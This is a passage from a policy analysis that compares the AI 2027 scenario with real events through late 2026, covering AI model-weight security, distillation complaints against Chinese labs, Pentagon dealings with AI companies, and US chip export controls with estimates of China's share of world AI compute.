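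Officials have publicly required AI companies to do very little to protect model weights from spies. The export order concerned who could use the models. Anthropic's promises in June concerned jailbreaks and testing, and only the proposed industry standard mentions security in general. Contracts for classified networks presumably carry strict security terms, but those terms aren't public and would primarily protect the military's data.

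The companies have done more on their own. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted an internal security standard called ASL-3, meant to stop criminal groups but not the most capable states. It also began limiting how much data could leave its systems at once, roughly the measure Dean had forecast companies would take in 2026. ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3, which the AI Futures Project thought Anthropic had not yet reached.

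No theft of a leading American company's model weights is publicly known. The main complaint against China has been distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In April Kratsios, the White House science director, similarly accused Chinese organisations in a memo to federal agencies and offered to share information with American companies.

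Distillation gives the copier some of a model's abilities, while theft of the weights gives it the whole system. Distillers pose as customers, so companies have to catch them by checking accounts and looking for suspicious patterns of use. Intelligence officers guarding the servers wouldn't help. If distillation remains China's main way of copying American models, the government will have much less reason to station its own people at AI companies. Real companies sell access to most of their best models, but in AI 2027 OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 to itself, which leaves China little to copy from outside.

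### Why a narrow lead matters

Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that the leading companies are zero to two months apart, rather than three to nine as in AI 2027. If they are right, the government can fall out with one company and still buy a nearly equal model from another. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude, and it had agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI. In AI 2027, the President does not have this option, because dropping OpenBrain would mean giving up much of the lead over China.

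A narrow lead also undermines the plan to take data centres from the trailing companies, because moving that much computing power to a new owner would take months, and a different company might be ahead by then. Restricting a single model achieves less when the lead is narrow. If Anthropic's tests were right, anyone who lost access to Fable on 12 June could have found the same software flaws with GPT-5.5. A government worried about hacking therefore has to deal with several companies at once, as officials began to do when they approached OpenAI about GPT-5.6.

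The narrow gap between the AI companies makes a single favoured company less likely, but mostly for as long as the gap lasts. In AI 2027, rivals seem to be catching up in late 2026 just before OpenBrain pulls away again, and its lead then grows because its AI systems speed up its research. A company that automated its research first might open a similar gap in 2027 or later. It might also keep its best model private, and comparisons of public models would then miss its lead.

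### Verdicts, and what secrecy hides

| Prediction | Date in the scenario | Closest real event | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon expands direct contracts | Late 2026 | Agreements with four companies in mid 2025 and eight on classified networks by June 2026 | Happened early |
| China steals model weights | February 2027 | No known theft; complaints about distillation | Not yet due |
| Military and intelligence staff join a company's security team | February 2027 | None known | Not yet due |
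| Everyone working on the models needs a clearance | May 2027 | Foreign staff lose access to two models for up to 18 days | Not yet due |
| Officials plan to use the DPA to give rivals' data centres to the leader | August 2027 | A reported threat to use the DPA against Anthropic | Not yet due |

The verdict on contracts is generous, because AI 2027 expected one main supplier. The threat to use the Defense Production Act came 18 months before the scenario's plan, but it doesn't count as that plan "in another form", because Hegseth wanted to change the terms on which one company sold its model, while the scenario's officials want to concentrate computing power in the company they favour.

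Most of these predictions describe things that a government would keep secret. Officials could draw up DPA plans without the public knowing, and a company whose weights were stolen might tell only the White House, as OpenBrain does. A clearance rule would be much harder to hide, because it would affect thousands of employees and some would lose their jobs. The lack of public reports is therefore fairly good evidence that no company has imposed such a rule on all its staff, weaker evidence that no weights have been stolen, and almost no evidence that contingency plans don't exist.

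Secrecy also makes conflict more visible than cooperation. The public learned of the Fable order because Anthropic announced it the same evening, and much of what is known about the Pentagon dispute comes from lawsuits. Companies that accept the government's terms have no reason to sue or complain. If another company had quietly agreed to tighter security or taken in intelligence officers, as OpenBrain does in AI 2027, there would be much less evidence of it than of Anthropic's refusal.

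## What the chip licensing record shows

Much of AI 2027's plot depends on export controls. China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026 and 10% in August 2027, when the White House tightens the controls. Even after China steals Agent-2, the shortage of computing power limits what it can do with the model. DeepCent works at half OpenBrain's pace, which the AI Futures Project attributes mainly to this shortage.

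*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the scenario's supplement on computing power, predicted that the controls would stay "poorly enforced", with large-scale smuggling, and that Chinese factories would make chips about three years behind Nvidia's. It counted the computing power China uses, wherever it is located, including about half of what smaller countries own, much of it in Malaysia and Singapore. By that count, China's share was 14% at the end of 2024 and would be about 13% at the end of 2027.

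### The rules in order

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces US export controls, decides which chips need a licence and who gets one. Apart from a brief tightening in April 2025, policy towards China loosened for about a year and then tightened.

| Date | Decision | Effect on China's access |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Biden's worldwide "diffusion" rule | Tighter on paper; never enforced |
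| April 2025 | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | BIS says it will not enforce the diffusion rule | Looser |
| July–August 2025 | H20 sales allowed again, for 15% of revenue | Looser |
| December 2025–January 2026 | H200 sales allowed, with a 25% cut | Looser |
| May 2026 | Guidance on Chinese-owned firms abroad | Tighter |
| November 2026 | Rule on data centres that supply Chinese companies | Tighter |
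| December 2026 | Three chip bills before Congress | Tighter, if they pass |

The diffusion rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, with different terms for different groups of countries, and controlled the export of some model weights. BIS dropped it after protests from industry and allies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

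Nvidia had designed the H20 chip to be weak enough to sell in China without a licence. On 9 April 2025, six days after AI 2027 came out, the government told the company that the H20 would need one. Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion. In July the administration reversed its decision, and in August it agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. Nvidia said in a filing that month that officials expected the 15% but had not published a regulation requiring it. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October.

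In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of the much stronger H200, with 25% going to the government. BIS set the terms in January in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then, officials had started from a presumption that they would refuse such a licence. Now they would judge each application on its merits if the exporter certified several things:

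- American customers would face no delays because of the sale.
- Total shipments of the chip to China would be at most half of what customers in the United States had received.
- The buyer would screen anyone using the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory would test samples in the United States before export.

The chips are made in Taiwan but pass through US customs because of the testing requirement. The government collects its share there through a separate 25% tariff. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the administration taxes the chips on their way in.

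Few of the AI chips that Washington approved for export to China had arrived by July 2026. BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped". In July the Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*.

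Beijing was a large part of the reason, because it restricted imports until August, when ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s under Chinese import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put each company's American allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Those chips had to go to Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter and then stopped shipping them (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next forecast (Betz, *Nvidia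 halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026).

### The tightening of 2026

When BIS dropped the diffusion rule, it left unclear whether Chinese-owned companies outside China still needed licences. Quartz (2026) reported that for a year, Chinese AI companies may have been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that a licence requirement dating from 2023 had applied all along, according to Greenberg Traurig. The guidance let data centres keep using the chips they had. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* called the number of chips sold to such subsidiaries unclear, and nobody has published a count.

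The November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), deals with rented computing power. A Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could still use one over the internet in somebody else's data centre. BIS now requires a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that supplies Chinese companies with computing power above a threshold equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100s. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

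BIS also required licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on. American companies are exempt if they report what they send. Finally, BIS repealed most of the diffusion rule, including its export controls on model weights. In AI 2027, by contrast, officials worry a great deal about weights leaving the country.

*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release, unusually credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. The decision therefore came from close to the President, as it does in AI 2027, but for a different reason. Congress was asking how many Nvidia chips had reached China illegally. Federal investigators are examining whether companies illegally rerouted chips, and the Commerce Department has restricted seven Asian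 firms.

In July, members of Congress moved three chip bills into the annual defence bill, to Beijing's annoyance (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose consent they needed, agreed to include them (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking machines, and the Chip Security Act would require ways of checking where exported chips are. None is law yet, but McGuire expected all three to pass by the end of the year (*After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2026).

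Two of the bills would put into law recommendations from the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan. The plan called for exploring location checks on advanced chips, closing gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment, and watching more closely where chips go in countries with a high risk of diversion. The administration acted on the risk of diversion 16 months later with the five-country licence requirement, after it had approved the H200. Unlike in AI 2027, Congress has pressed for stricter chip controls than the White House had adopted.

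### What an H200 adds

BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. The H200 does 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, as the South China Morning Post reported. The H20 does 296 trillion, so its TPP is 2,368, the score given in *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*. The H200's TPP is 6.7 times the H20's.

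TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) put the H200 at 13 times the speed of the H20. But its H200 figure, 3,958 trillion operations per second, includes a shortcut that skips zeros and doubles the nominal speed, while its H20 figure doesn't. Without the shortcut for either chip, the ratio is again 6.7.

Dean measured computing power in H100-equivalents of about 15,800 TPP each, so one H200 counts as almost exactly one. If Nvidia charged about $27,000 a chip, its $2.4 billion in sales came to roughly 89,000 H200s. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The delivered chips would add about 3% to that, and less in practice if many of them are in Hong Kong without power.

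The licences would have made a much bigger difference if China had received all 879,000 approved chips. If each chip counted as one unit, China's total would have grown by 31%. This is a rough figure because some of the chips are AMD's and may be weaker. The administration approved more than three times the 250,000 legal imports that AI 2027 had assumed, but Chinese buyers had received almost none of the approved chips by July.

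### The argument over sales

The administration's main strategic argument is that Chinese companies will use somebody's chips, and that the United States is better off if they use American ones. In support of this, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that China's developers should become addicted to American technology. Sales to China would also help pay for Nvidia's research and deprive Huawei, its main Chinese competitor, of customers. The government would benefit too, since it receives a quarter of the revenue. TechInsights estimated that Chinese demand could reach $40–50 billion if supply allowed, which would give the government at least $10 billion, compared with $600 million from the actual $2.4 billion.

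Critics answer that China lacks computing power more than anything else, so selling it gives away the main American advantage. The Institute for Progress, in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, called H200 sales a substantial departure from the administration's strategy of denying powerful computing to rivals. By the institute's count, the H200's performance is almost ten times the level at which controls begin. The 50% limit is generous, since it allows one H200 to go to China for every two that American customers have received.

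The main question in this dispute is how many AI chips Huawei can make. If it could soon supply China by itself, Nvidia would lose a market and the United States would gain little by refusing to sell. The Council on Foreign Relations deliberately assumed a high output of two million Huawei AI chips in 2026, and still found that they would amount to only 4% of Nvidia's computing power, falling to 2% in 2027. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a similar figure for 2026 and projects that the share could drop to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. On these numbers the critics have the better argument, because Huawei can't make enough chips to replace American ones, so American chips would mostly add to what China has.

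The dependence argument has also been poorly tested, because Beijing limits chip imports to build up China's own industry. It will not let Chinese companies become dependent on American chips, however many licences Washington grants.

### What licences cannot show

The number of chips licensed can be far from the number delivered, as the 879,000 chips show. Licensing records also leave out chips that reach China without a licence. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000. Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to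 China.

Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips, shows how hard it is to separate legal from illegal trade. McGuire says it became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after a change of ownership made it Singaporean on paper. Washington had barred sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad three weeks before the certification. Megaspeed had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, yet it went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips. Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. In the Senate on 3 December, Huang didn't say how many chips Megaspeed had received. McGuire also says the November rule left a gap by letting Chinese-owned firms inside the United States keep buying AI chips without a licence.

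Rented computing power is even harder to count because the chips never enter China and so don't pass through its customs. ChinaTalk says its estimate is uncertain mainly because of remote access and smuggling. The November rule may eventually improve the numbers, since data centres above the threshold will have to tell BIS about their Chinese customers when they apply.

### China's share and the verdicts

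Several estimates of China's share of world AI compute are near the scenario's 12%. The scenario gives China 3 million H100-equivalents in mid 2026, which implies a world total of 25 million. ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million, which comes from two separate pieces of work that nearly agreed, would be 11% of that total. Epoch AI's smuggling report implies that China had about 2 million at the end of 2025, which is also 11% if Dean's forecast of 18 million worldwide was right. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) cites an Epoch estimate of roughly 15%.

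The prediction of about 12% is rated "happened on time", with low confidence. ChinaTalk considers its own figure reliable only to within an order of magnitude, and the world totals come from the AI 2027 team. The mix of sources probably also differed from the one AI 2027 described, with fewer legal imports and perhaps fewer Huawei chips. American policy only partly explains the low share. If every chip that BIS approved had arrived by mid 2026, China's share would have been about 14%, and Beijing's import limits did much to prevent that.

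When AI 2027 came out, Chinese companies could not legally buy an H200. They now can, with a licence, if Nvidia resumes shipping. Washington has therefore moved in the opposite direction from the scenario on direct sales, but it has become stricter than it was in April 2025 on rented computing power and sales through third countries. The scenario's August 2027 tightening gets the rating "happened in another form" because officials acted to limit China's computing power nine months earlier than in the scenario, and for different reasons. They were responding to smuggling and a scandal at Nvidia, while the scenario's White House acts because AI has begun to speed up its own development.

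The scenario's prediction that China will have 10% of the world's AI compute in August 2027 can't be checked yet, but it may prove too high. Dean expected the world to have about 80 million H100-equivalents in late 2027, so 10% would be 8 million, nearly three times ChinaTalk's estimate of what China has now. Huawei can't supply that many, Nvidia has stopped shipping to China, and the new rule makes large-scale renting harder. Unless smuggling grows enormously or large H200 sales resume, China's share could fall below 10% without further action by the White House.
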